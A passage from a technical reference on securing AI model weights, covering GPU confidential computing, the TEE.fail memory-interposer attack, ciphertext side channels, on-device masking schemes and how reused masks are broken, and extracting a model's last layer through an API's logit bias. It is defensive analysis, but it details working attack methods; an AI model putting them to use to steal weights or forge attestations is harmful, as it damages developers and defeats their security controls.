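Gu and colleagues found some small leaks in the traffic between the VM and the GPU. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves much of their metadata readable, so a hostile host can see which operations are in progress and perhaps reorder or repeat some. Larger transfers also take measurably longer, which can reveal their size. These leaks didn't expose any weights. But the weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, and much of its code is closed, so Gu and colleagues could only reason about how that path should work and marked its security as unknown.

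### Hopper and Blackwell

The GPUs that share a frontier model exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. The weights mostly stay where they are during inference. But someone who recorded enough of each layer's inputs and outputs could try to work out the weights one layer at a time, which is probably much easier than working from the model's final answers.

Hopper GPUs don't encrypt NVLink traffic, as NVIDIA (2025) confirms in its August release notes for "Protected PCIe", the mode that gives eight Hopper GPUs to one confidential VM. Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, but customers had to wait for the software. The same release notes still limited a confidential VM to one B200, the main Blackwell data-centre GPU. A user later confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer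 forum, that eight B200s worked together with version 590 of the driver.

NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends one protected domain across a rack of 72 GPUs, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Jain and colleagues point out that the network between racks is outside any such domain, so a developer whose model spans several racks has to encrypt that traffic separately.

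Blackwell can also work without the bounce buffer. If the processor supports it, the two chips encrypt the PCIe link directly, so they don't have to copy everything through shared memory.

Sources conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts the contents of HBM. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell both only control access to HBM and leave the weights there as plaintext. They are right about Hopper, but neither claim about Blackwell is well supported. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and tested no security properties, while Jain and colleagues rely on earlier work by Gu's group, which tested Hopper.

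NVIDIA has not plainly said whether the B200 encrypts the contents of its HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, and they briefly mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but they never state that the contents of HBM are encrypted. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell card, encrypts traffic to and from its memory chips, which are separate from the processor. The B200 entry has no such statement. NVIDIA probably encrypts memory that someone could tap from outside and relies on access controls and packaging to protect HBM, which is sealed in the same package as the processor.

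The answer matters mainly for an attacker who can read the memory without going through the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design isn't meant to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks." Gu and colleagues count opening the package to probe HBM as one of these attacks, and note that trying it would probably destroy the chip. If an attacker instead found a flaw that made the GPU output the contents of its memory, encryption would probably not help, because the GPU would decrypt the data before outputting it.

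### What the protection costs

Confidential computing barely slows the arithmetic, since the chip still multiplies ordinary numbers. The extra time goes into communication. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that each command from the processor to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. If the software sends n commands for each round of token generation, then

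$$\text{extra time per round} \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

The test used Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, with eight requests running at once. The vLLM software sent about 185 commands per round, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a round that had taken 4.51. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

That slowdown is largely avoidable. Software can record a sequence of commands and have the GPU replay it as a single command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per round, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Serving more requests in each round also helps, because the fixed delay becomes a smaller part of the total time. With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds a second slowdown that depends on how much data the GPUs exchange.

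Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the older H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on the B300, a later Blackwell chip.

| Model and hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, one H100 (Chrapek and colleagues) | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, unmodified software (Asad and Grunseid) | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
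| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, patched software (Asad and Grunseid) | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, up to 32 requests | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), four B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 1,024 in, 2,048 out, 32 requests | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 1,024 in, 2,048 out, 32 requests | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 1,024 in, 256 out, 32 requests | 14% |
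| Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server (NVIDIA) | 1,024 in, 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests | 2–7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server (NVIDIA) | 8,192 in, 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests | 1–3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings lost 2% or less. The typical loss was still only a few per cent. Jain and colleagues cite overheads of 10 to 20% as a reason why most inference runs without confidential computing. That reason mostly no longer applies on current chips with well-configured software. But an operator who switches on confidential computing without adjusting the software may lose a third of the server's output, and could easily conclude that the protection slows the server too much.

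Loading the model slows down more, but this matters less because it happens only once per restart. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a 1 TB model, loading takes 36 seconds instead of about two and a half. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, which is a serious expense on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

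A model can also run without a GPU, entirely inside the processor's TEE, though this suits small models better than frontier ones. Chrapek and colleagues found that the TEE reduced Llama 2's throughput by about 5 to 11% on one Intel processor, and by 12 to 24% under TDX when the model was spread over two.

### What encrypted memory can reveal

AES-GCM uses a new nonce for every message, so the same weight encrypted twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts. Doing this for main memory would require the processor to store and look up a counter for every small block. Intel's early SGX design had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. To reach a terabyte, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, which AMD uses as well. The ciphertext then depends only on the key K, the value v and its address a:

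$$C = E_K\big(v \oplus T(a)\big) \oplus T(a)$$

T(a) is a mask computed from the address. It makes equal values at different addresses encrypt to different ciphertexts. But if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext doesn't change, so an observer who can't read the value can still tell that it stayed the same.

The small unit from the beginning of this reference has weights of 0.5 and −2, a bias of 1, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If both inputs are 1, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were +2, it would output 3.5. When the program writes the output to an address that already holds 0, the ciphertext stays the same if the weight is −2 and changes if it is +2, so an observer who sees the ciphertext learns something about the weight without decrypting anything.

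In 2024, Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, used many such clues to produce working models. They recorded which memory writes left the ciphertext unchanged while a protected model ran, then fed that record to a neural network trained to generate weights from it. The attacker needed to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task. One run of the protected model was enough to produce a model that answered a yes/no question. For a task with more categories, the method built a separate yes/no model for each category.

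Yuan and colleagues tried this on well-known network designs, including ResNet and a Transformer, with data that included everyday photographs and X-rays. They generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which scored between 77 and 97% on test data. These weights did a similar job to the originals but were not copies of them. Guessing gets about half of an evenly balanced set of yes/no questions right, so the lower scores are modest. The attacked models also did narrow tasks on ordinary processors, which is very different from a language model with hundreds of billions of weights running on a GPU.

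The original attacks of this type worked because the hypervisor on AMD servers could read the ciphertext in a confidential VM's memory. In response to the ciphertext attacks that preceded HyperTheft, AMD added "ciphertext hiding" to its Zen 5 server processors. This stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, which closes the software route that HyperTheft would use. The encryption is still deterministic, however, so someone who taps the wires between the processor and its memory can make the same comparisons of ciphertext.

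### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the data passing between a processor and a memory module using an interposer, a device placed between the two. They built theirs with second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that two other recent attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already tapped the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, which current servers use.

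The attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its operating system. A TEE is supposed to withstand a hostile operating system, so physical access is the only new requirement.

The target was the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestations for its TEEs. To sign something, the processor's software first writes a small table of values to memory. It then works through a secret number digit by digit, and each digit determines which entry it uses next. The entries are encrypted, but the observer has seen each one's ciphertext as it was written and recognises it when it appears again. If the fourth entry appears, the digit is 3, because the digits start from 0. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key by observing a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date.

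Whoever has that key can sign an attestation report for any program on any computer. Chuang and colleagues also found that they could present an NVIDIA report from another computer's GPU as their own. Together, the two reports let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without a TEE.

This is a more serious threat than tapping the memory for the weights. A KMS that accepts any valid pair of reports would send the DEK to the attacker's unprotected machine. The attacker still needs the encrypted weights, the wrapped DEK and a way to reach the KMS, but doesn't need physical access to the developer's servers, because the Intel key can come from a machine bought for the purpose.

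AMD's processors were vulnerable too. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 chip, even though ciphertext hiding was enabled.

Intel and AMD responded with advisories. According to SecurityWeek, both companies said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, as they had said about the two DDR4 attacks. That position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it is less help to a developer who adopted confidential computing so that they wouldn't have to trust the cloud company.

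It also fits badly with NVIDIA's description of the combined system. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a main goal, and said interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA can encrypt the PCIe link, but it depends on Intel and AMD to protect the DDR memory, which TEE.fail attacks with an interposer.

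The most thorough remedy would be memory encryption that gives a different result each time the same data is written. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change the encryption circuit in existing processors, so this remedy requires new hardware. They add that designing such encryption for a terabyte of memory is still a research problem. In the meantime, they suggest that users check where a machine is, or accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects that had been accepting TEEs from anyone who joined have begun to do this.

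A frontier developer can use such a list more easily than a blockchain can, because the developer's cloud provider can tell it which processors it is renting. But the list doesn't stop a technician from tapping a listed machine, so somebody still has to guard the building and inspect the hardware.

### CloakLM: hiding the layout

Many servers don't use confidential computing, and even on those that do, the weights are probably stored in HBM as plaintext. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to make a copy of that memory hard to use.

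It covers three kinds of attacker: someone on another machine or VM in the same data centre, someone who controls another customer's GPU on the same fast network, and someone with physical access to the hardware. Jain and colleagues use two earlier attacks as templates. In Hermes, researchers recorded PCIe traffic and rebuilt a neural network from it with no loss of accuracy. In TunnelS, an attacker with a modified driver copies GPU memory over the PCIe link while the link is idle. Both attacks depend on software storing the weights in long, orderly runs.

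CloakLM breaks up that order by loading the layers in random sequence, so that someone watching the traffic can't tell which comes first, and by scattering the model across GPU memory in 2 MB pages, which it can reshuffle later. The GPU keeps a private table of where each page is, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

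For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the share of the model stored in unbroken runs fell from 91% to about 2%. Jain and colleagues then acted as the attacker, with a copy of the GPU's memory, knowledge of the architecture and one correct answer to check guesses against. They reassembled up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in that time with it. They tried different orders of the memory pages until the model gave the right answer, and the 32 pages in 64 MB can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders.

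The test used a software emulation of Hermes, without real snooping equipment, on a small yes/no classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing. The meaningless traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which would hardly stop a thief. The defence added little delay. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had no measurable effect on speed if done rarely, while the extra traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading, depending on the model.

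These results show that one fairly simple attack fails. The pages still contain readable weights, and a thief can take the copy home and work on it for months. The number of possible arrangements is enormous, but the thief may not need to try them all. They could test one layer at a time, or look for statistical patterns that continue from one page to the next. If the developer had built the model by retraining a public one, the thief could place each page by finding the most similar part of the public model. Jain and colleagues did not test any of these methods.

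The CloakLM paper acknowledges this limit, describing its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and accepting that determined attackers may eventually find a way around the defence. But it also sets a demanding standard, that rebuilding the model should cost more than training an equivalent one, and eight hours of failed guessing is nowhere near enough to establish that. CloakLM is a worthwhile low-overhead extra layer, particularly on hardware without a TEE, but a developer shouldn't treat a shuffled model as an encrypted one.

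### Why not compute on encrypted weights?

Homomorphic encryption would remove the problem altogether, because the server would never hold readable weights. A toy version shows both how it works and why it is slow. Let the secret key be an odd number p. To encrypt a single bit m, choose a random number q and a small random number r, and compute

$$c = pq + 2r + m$$

Decrypting c means dividing it by p and taking the remainder, which is 2r + m as long as 2r + m is smaller than p. If the remainder is odd, the bit is 1.

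With p = 101, two encryptions of the bit 1 might be 512 (q = 5, r = 3) and 712 (q = 7, r = 2). A server that doesn't know p can multiply them to get 364,544. Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1.

The random part grows with each multiplication and can make decryption fail. Multiplying the two ciphertexts also multiplied their remainders, 7 and 5, to give 35. If the server multiplies by 712 again, the remainder should be 175, but that is more than 101, so it wraps around to 74. Because 74 is even, the answer decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

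Practical schemes use far larger numbers and different mathematics, but noise still accumulates in them, and during a long calculation the server has to reduce it with a slow procedure. The ciphertexts are also much bigger than the data. In the toy example, one bit became a ten-bit number. The schemes suited to neural networks offer mainly addition and multiplication, so the server has to approximate other functions, such as the one that turns negative numbers into zero, with a long series of those two operations.

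A language model performs billions of multiplications across dozens of layers for every token. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption makes computation up to 10,000 times slower and data up to 10,000 times larger, and report that even small image-recognition networks take minutes to process an input under it. At that upper figure, an answer that normally takes 20 seconds would take more than two days, and a 1 TB model would grow to 10 petabytes. Running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead adds an overhead of a few per cent.

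Faster hardware and better schemes will narrow the gap, but both must improve a lot before a developer would consider running a frontier model this way. Another problem is that the result of an encrypted calculation is also encrypted, so the server can't read the model's next token. Somebody with the secret key has to decrypt the scores for each token before the next round can begin, and that key then needs the same protection as the weights.

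## Does encryption work when the model runs on a customer's device?

Encryption protects a model in transit and in the device's storage. But the device has to decrypt the model to run it, and the device belongs to the person the developer wants to keep out. Unlike a thief in a data centre, who has to get in, work quickly and avoid setting off alarms, the device's owner can take months, install any software, open the case, and buy another device if the first one breaks. If a developer ships the same model to a million customers, only one of them has to succeed, because that person can post the weights for everyone else.

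### What researchers found in phone apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) conducted the first large survey of how app developers protect their models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone. To check whether the models were encrypted, they measured how random each file looked, since an encrypted file looks almost perfectly random. In 602 of the apps (41%), the models were readable, so anyone could unpack the app and take the file.

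Sun and colleagues attacked the encrypted models as a moderately skilled thief would, by running the apps on their own phone and using a common debugging tool to copy the decrypted models from memory. They report that this worked for 66% of the protected apps. That figure probably counts only the apps they were able to test, because the 18 different models they extracted appeared in 347 apps, which they give as 43% of all apps with protected models.

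Some developers had encrypted their models several times, or had encrypted the program code as well. This didn't help, because the app still had to put a readable model in memory to run it. Many apps shared models bought from the same suppliers. One encrypted model, which checks whether a camera is looking at a live face, turned up in 81 apps. A thief who extracts such a model can practise fooling it in private, which matters if banks use it to check identities.

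These figures are more than six years old, and there seems to be no recent count on the same scale. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review the research on models on phones but don't survey apps again. They consider it practical for attackers to steal a model from their own phones, though they note that unusual encryption and custom software can make a model hard to find and reconstruct. According to *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), someone with privileged access to a running device can still intercept a model as it loads, even if the device never stores a readable copy. The researchers didn't need to do this for SafetyCore itself, an Android component that classifies sensitive images, because they recovered its model without running it.

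### Why a phone's TEE can't simply hold the model

A TEE would stop the device's owner from reading the decrypted model in memory. Many phones already have one, usually built on Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor's work between an ordinary side and a secure side with its own memory. But phone makers designed the secure side for small jobs such as checking fingerprints.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives TrustZone's memory as 16 to 64 MB and the memory of Intel's early SGX enclaves as about 128 MB. One grid of weights in one of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, takes up 224 MB in the number format the calculations need. Phone TEEs can't hold the tens of gigabytes that server TEEs can.

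The other obstacle is speed. A phone's TEE generally can't use the graphics chip efficiently, and Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with on-device models relied on that chip.

Researchers first tried putting only the most sensitive layers in the TEE, which left the rest of the model readable. Later designs instead disguise the weights and keep them in ordinary memory, where the graphics chip can use them quickly. The TEE holds only the small secret needed to recover the correct results.

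### How masking works

Suppose a layer multiplies an input x by a grid of weights W. Before shipping the model, the developer shuffles the rows of W into a secret order. If S is the shuffle and S⁻¹ undoes it, the device stores S⁻¹W. The TEE knows S and has to shuffle the input to match. It can't do this in the open, because the owner could compare the input before and after and read off the shuffle. So it first adds a random mask m:

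$$(x+m)S \cdot S^{-1}W = xW + mW$$

The graphics chip does this multiplication and returns the result. The TEE then subtracts mW, which leaves the correct answer, xW.

The two-input unit from the start of this reference had weights of 0.5 and −2. Shuffled, they become −2 and 0.5. With inputs of 4 and 1 and a mask of 3 and 5, the masked inputs are 7 and 6, which the TEE sends in shuffled order, as 6 and 7. The graphics chip computes 6 × (−2) + 7 × 0.5 = −8.5. The mask contributes 3 × 0.5 + 5 × (−2), which is also −8.5. Subtracting that leaves 0, and adding the bias of 1 gives 1, as before.

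Real systems first convert all the numbers to integers and let them wrap around at a large prime. A completely random mask then makes every possible masked input equally likely, so an observer learns nothing about the original input from the masked input alone.

The difficulty is computing mW. If the mask is new each time, the TEE has to multiply it by the whole of W, which is the work the scheme was meant to move out of the TEE. Saini and colleagues measured this on a real SGX processor, using a scheme of this kind called TransLinkGuard to protect Llama 3 8B. With new masks, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds to appear.

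The tempting shortcut is to prepare a small set of masks, n₁ to n_K, and work out each one's effect in advance. For every input, the TEE picks new random multipliers α and combines the stored results:

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i n_i, \qquad mW = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i (n_i W)$$

With ten stored masks, the first word appeared after 3.6 seconds, and the memory needed for each layer fell from 224 MB to 0.7 MB. The combined mask is different every time, so the TEE still appears to be using new randomness.

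### Why reused masks cancel out

Suppose that each input consists of three numbers and that every mask is a multiple of (1, 2, 4). The TEE masks the input (3, 10, 1) twice, adding 5 times (1, 2, 4) the first time and 9 times (1, 2, 4) the second. An observer sees (8, 20, 21) and then (12, 28, 37). In both, the second number minus twice the first is 4, as it is in the original input. The mask always adds twice as much to the second number as to the first, so it cancels out in this subtraction.

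The same thing happens on a larger scale in a language model. In Llama 3 8B, the masked input has 14,336 numbers, but combinations of ten stored masks can vary in only ten independent directions. After seeing slightly more than ten masks, an observer can work out those directions and build a filter C that removes all of them:

$$(x+m)C = xC$$

The filter lets almost all of the input through. The device's owner controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including what goes into it, and can therefore compare known inputs with the filtered results to learn the secret shuffle, and from it the weights. This is the same mistake as reusing a nonce in AES-GCM, because a mask is safe only if nothing about it repeats.

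| Model | Size of one weight grid in each layer | Time to recover one layer's shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 224 MB | 6 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 441 MB | 14 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 896 MB | 25 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.25 GB | 101 minutes |

Saini and colleagues got these times with a simple program that used one processor thread. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a few hours, and the 126 layers of the largest about nine days. The recovered copy of Llama 3 8B scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

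They tested the attack on faithful simulations of the masking protocols, not on a commercial product. They did not test whether a real system might notice the unusual inputs and slow the attacker down. But the attack needs no flaw in the TEE. Storing more masks only lengthens the attack proportionally, and using a random subset of them each time requires the attacker to collect more samples.

A secure version would need new masks prepared by someone else. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send them, each for a single use. For Llama 3 8B, the server would have to send about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 500 MB for a thousand-token answer, even if it sent only the masks' effects and a short seed for generating the masks. The device would also need a constant connection, and the server would do some of the model's multiplications. Many developers would find it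 easier to run the whole model on the server.

### Amulet, MirageNet and LoREnc

Three recent designs hide the weights in other ways. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises every layer at once, so the device rarely has to use the TEE. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image-recognition networks by breaking up their kernels, the small grids of weights that such networks slide across a picture. *LoREnc* encrypts only part of a model and removes the most influential part of each weight grid.

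| Scheme | What it hides | Reported cost | What it assumes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amulet (Mao and colleagues) | All the weights, mixed with secret random matrices | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected running time, plus preparation before each run | Any way to read the TEE's memory; copying through outputs |
| MirageNet (Zheng and colleagues) | Kernels, which it splits, shuffles and mixes with decoys | About 29% less throughput than a system that already combines a TEE and a GPU | Any flaw in the TEE |
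| *LoREnc* | A small but dominant part of each weight grid | Under 1% | Leaked keys and physical side channels |

Amulet multiplies the input X by secret matrices P and Q₁ and changes the weights to match:

$$(PXQ_1)(Q_1^{-1}WQ_2) = P(XW)Q_2$$

With single numbers, suppose the input is 4, the weight is 0.5, and P, Q₁ and Q₂ are 5, 2 and 3. The TEE disguises the input as 4 × 5 × 2 = 40, and the disguised weight is 0.5 ÷ 2 × 3 = 0.75. Their product is 30, which is the right answer, 2, multiplied by 5 and 3. The next layer's weights are already adjusted for the factor of 3, so the calculation can continue outside the TEE until the end, when the TEE recovers the answer.

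Mao and colleagues prepare new masks for the input and several other steps before each run, which avoids the error that Saini's group exploited. They don't count this preparation as running time. It took 0.7 seconds for GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model with about 120 million weights, on a task that needs only one pass through the model. Writing a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes, which would require about 12 minutes of preparation if each pass needed new masks. The disguised files can also be much larger than the originals. One image network grew from 223 to 677 MB.

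Mao and colleagues offer a proof that someone watching everything outside the TEE learns nothing about the weights, however many queries they make. The claim seems too strong. Many networks turn negative numbers into zero between layers, and Amulet lets the graphics chip do this on a table whose values have been shuffled and multiplied by positive random numbers. Neither step changes a value's sign, so the observer can count the negative values and choose different inputs to see how the count changes. Since the count depends on the weights, it reveals something about them. That may be far too little to rebuild a model, but Mao and colleagues did not test this.

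The proof also assumes that the TEE picks its matrices uniformly from all invertible matrices, but the program fills them with ordinary rounded numbers between −1 and 1.

MirageNet, which calls its scheme ConvShatter, offers no such proof. The scheme writes each kernel as a combination of shared pieces and a remainder, adds fake kernels, and shuffles them all together. The graphics chip processes all of them, and the TEE holds the information on which results to combine. Zheng and colleagues then attacked the scheme by comparing the disguised weights with those of public models and training a copy using a tenth of the original training data. When the model was unprotected, the stolen copy was 2.6 times as accurate as a copy made only by querying the model. The ratio was 2.25 for an older scheme called Soter and 0.56 for MirageNet.

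A thief can always ignore the disguised weights and query the model instead, so a ratio below one is no better than perfect secrecy. At best, MirageNet makes the weights useless to the thief. The result is also open to doubt. The setup procedure creates one mask and calculates its effect in advance. The running procedure calls for new noise with each input but subtracts the effect calculated earlier. That gives the right answer only if the mask stays the same, and in that case subtracting one masked input from another removes the mask. The paper is evidently unfinished too, since its abstract gives a 16% saving followed by a note to replace it with the real value.

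A few simple patterns account for much of what a grid of model weights does, and LoREnc uses this to protect the model. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has 16.8 million weights, but its four strongest patterns fit in about 33,000 numbers. LoREnc subtracts these patterns from the model, puts them in the adapters that specialise the model for particular tasks, and holds back part of each adapter as a key. Without the key, a protected GPT-2 answered a prompt with quotation marks and the letter "a", which it kept repeating.

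Retraining repairs some of this damage. The original image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored 0.267 on a measure of how well its pictures matched their descriptions, and the protected version scored 0.118. Retraining on 100,000 examples raised the protected version's score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. *LoREnc* describes this as far below the original, but a thief might be satisfied with it, and could retrain on more examples.

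An authorised device gets the key from its TEE and uses it in every layer. The overhead of under 1% suggests that the device uses the key in ordinary memory. If so, the device's owner can copy the key while the model runs, in an attack much like the one Sun and colleagues used on phone apps. The scheme's threat model does not cover leaked keys.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system called AdaLoc, which sets a small group of influential weights to zero and keeps their true values as a key. On a test with 100 categories, the locked model was right 1.02% of the time, about the same as guessing. The developer can later update the model by changing only the key, so customers don't have to download the whole model again. The paper points out that a locked copy remains useless after it leaks, while a TEE protects a model only while it stays inside.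 But AdaLoc also relies on a TEE or similar hardware to guard the key, and the paper excludes attacks on that hardware.

### Running the whole model inside the TEE

A model doesn't need to be disguised if it is small enough to run entirely inside the chip's secure area. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) ran complete models inside one such area, TrustZone, on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and industrial machines. The developer encrypts the model with AES-GCM and writes a secret into the chip's fuses, tiny components that can be set only once. Only software in the secure area can read that secret and derive the decryption key from it. The device doesn't need an internet connection.

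Software normally needs a lot of rewriting to run in TrustZone. Vandenberghe and colleagues avoided most of this by converting each model into WebAssembly, a portable program format, and running it inside the TEE with a program that executes WebAssembly. MobileNetV2, an image-recognition model, ran 5.6% slower inside the TEE than the same WebAssembly program did outside it. An ordinary compiled version outside the TEE was about twice as fast as the protected one, so most of the slowdown came from the conversion to WebAssembly.

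An ordinary compiled version for the TEE was 14.9 MiB, which was too large to load. The WebAssembly version fit because it could use memory beyond its normal allowance, which left less for other programs in the TEE. MobileNetV2 has about 3.5 million weights, and Llama 3 8B has more than 2,000 times as many. The system also can't use the graphics chip or more than one processor thread. These limits make it suitable for a camera that counts parts on an assembly line, but not for a phone assistant.

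A customer with its own data centre can use servers with confidential computing to run a large model without masking. But that customer also controls the building, so it could carry out a physical attack like TEE.fail.

### What if the owner breaks into the TEE?

Every design here assumes that data inside the TEE stays secret. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude side channels, invasive physical attacks and fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip to cause an error, such as skipping a security check. They also assume that the TEE's own software has no exploitable bugs. Mao and colleagues leave side channels to other defences. Researchers often make such assumptions to study one problem at a time, but a device's owner is best placed to violate them.

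Some of these attacks don't require opening the device. Huang and colleagues describe how researchers worked out a model's architecture from a phone's power consumption, and how others inferred details of a model from its use of the processor's cache. These experiments targeted models running normally, so they don't show that anyone can recover a large model from a TEE. But they do show that an attacker can learn about a model without reading the contents of memory.

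The disguise protects the weights only while the TEE is secure. In Amulet, the TEE decrypts the entire model before disguising it, so an attacker who can read the TEE at that moment gets the original weights. In the other masking schemes, an attacker only needs to copy the shuffles, coefficients or keys, which are much smaller than the model. Giving each device a different key doesn't solve this, because every device still has the same underlying model.

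A developer that learns of a broken TEE can refuse to send keys to more devices of that type if the devices have to request them. Amulet's devices have to pass attestation before they receive a key. Vandenberghe's group avoided this requirement so that their devices could start without a connection, but this means the developer can't refuse them keys later.

A sound proof about the masking would rule out every attack on the disguised weights, including unknown ones, as long as the system meets the proof's assumptions exactly. It would not cover the TEE. Tests like those of MirageNet and LoREnc show only that particular attacks failed, and later attacks have often weakened defenses in this field. ShadowNet and Soter both disguised the weights they gave to the graphics chip, but later researchers undid much of the protection by comparing those weights with public models. Huang and colleagues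 describe a newer attack, ArrowMatch, that does the same to language models by matching the directions of their weights. Such comparisons work best when the developer built the model by retraining a public one, as many developers of phone apps do.

These defences can still be worthwhile for a small model that the developer replaces every few months, because a thief who needs a year to extract it gets an outdated model. A frontier developer has much more to lose if even one customer extracts its model. It is safer to keep the best model on guarded servers and ship only a model whose theft the developer could tolerate.

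## Can a model be copied without taking its weights?

A server can encrypt a model's answer on its way to the customer, but the customer has to be able to read it. Encryption therefore can't stop anyone with an account from collecting as many answers as they can pay for and studying them to learn about the model.

People call several things "model theft". An outsider may calculate some of the model's actual weights from its outputs, train a separate model to imitate it, or use the original through somebody else's account without copying anything.

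### Recovering the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract precise weights from commercial language models through ordinary queries. They targeted the last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The earlier layers reduce the user's text to a list of d numbers called the hidden vector, h. The last layer multiplies it by a grid of weights W, which has one row for each token:

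$$z = Wh$$

The result z contains perhaps 100,000 scores, but d is usually only a few thousand. The scores therefore can't vary independently, and this reveals d.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens, a hidden size of 2, and a grid W with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt with the hidden vector (3, 1) gets the scores 3, 1, 4 and 5. Another with the hidden vector (1, 2) gets 1, 2, 3 and 0. A third prompt gets 5, 5, 10 and 5, which is the first set of scores plus twice the second. Every further set will also be a mixture of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the scores can conclude that the hidden size is 2.

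The same method works on real models, with some allowance for rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues tested it on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. The number of clearly independent responses rose with each query until it reached 2,048, and then stopped rising.

The responses also reveal most of what there is to know about W. Writing the first two toy responses as columns gives

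$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\\4&3\\5&0\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker knows the grid on the left but not the small grid on the right, G, whose columns are the two hidden vectors. A model with the last layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same scores, so the attacker can't tell from the scores which version the developer uses. The attacker therefore recovers the layer only "up to a linear transformation".

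Commercial services did not return raw scores. OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests, returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to an unlikely token i, which pushed it into the top five beside a reference token R. If y stands for the reported logarithms, the difference between the original scores is

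$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Each query compared four tokens with the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 25,000 queries per prompt. This was still cheap:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
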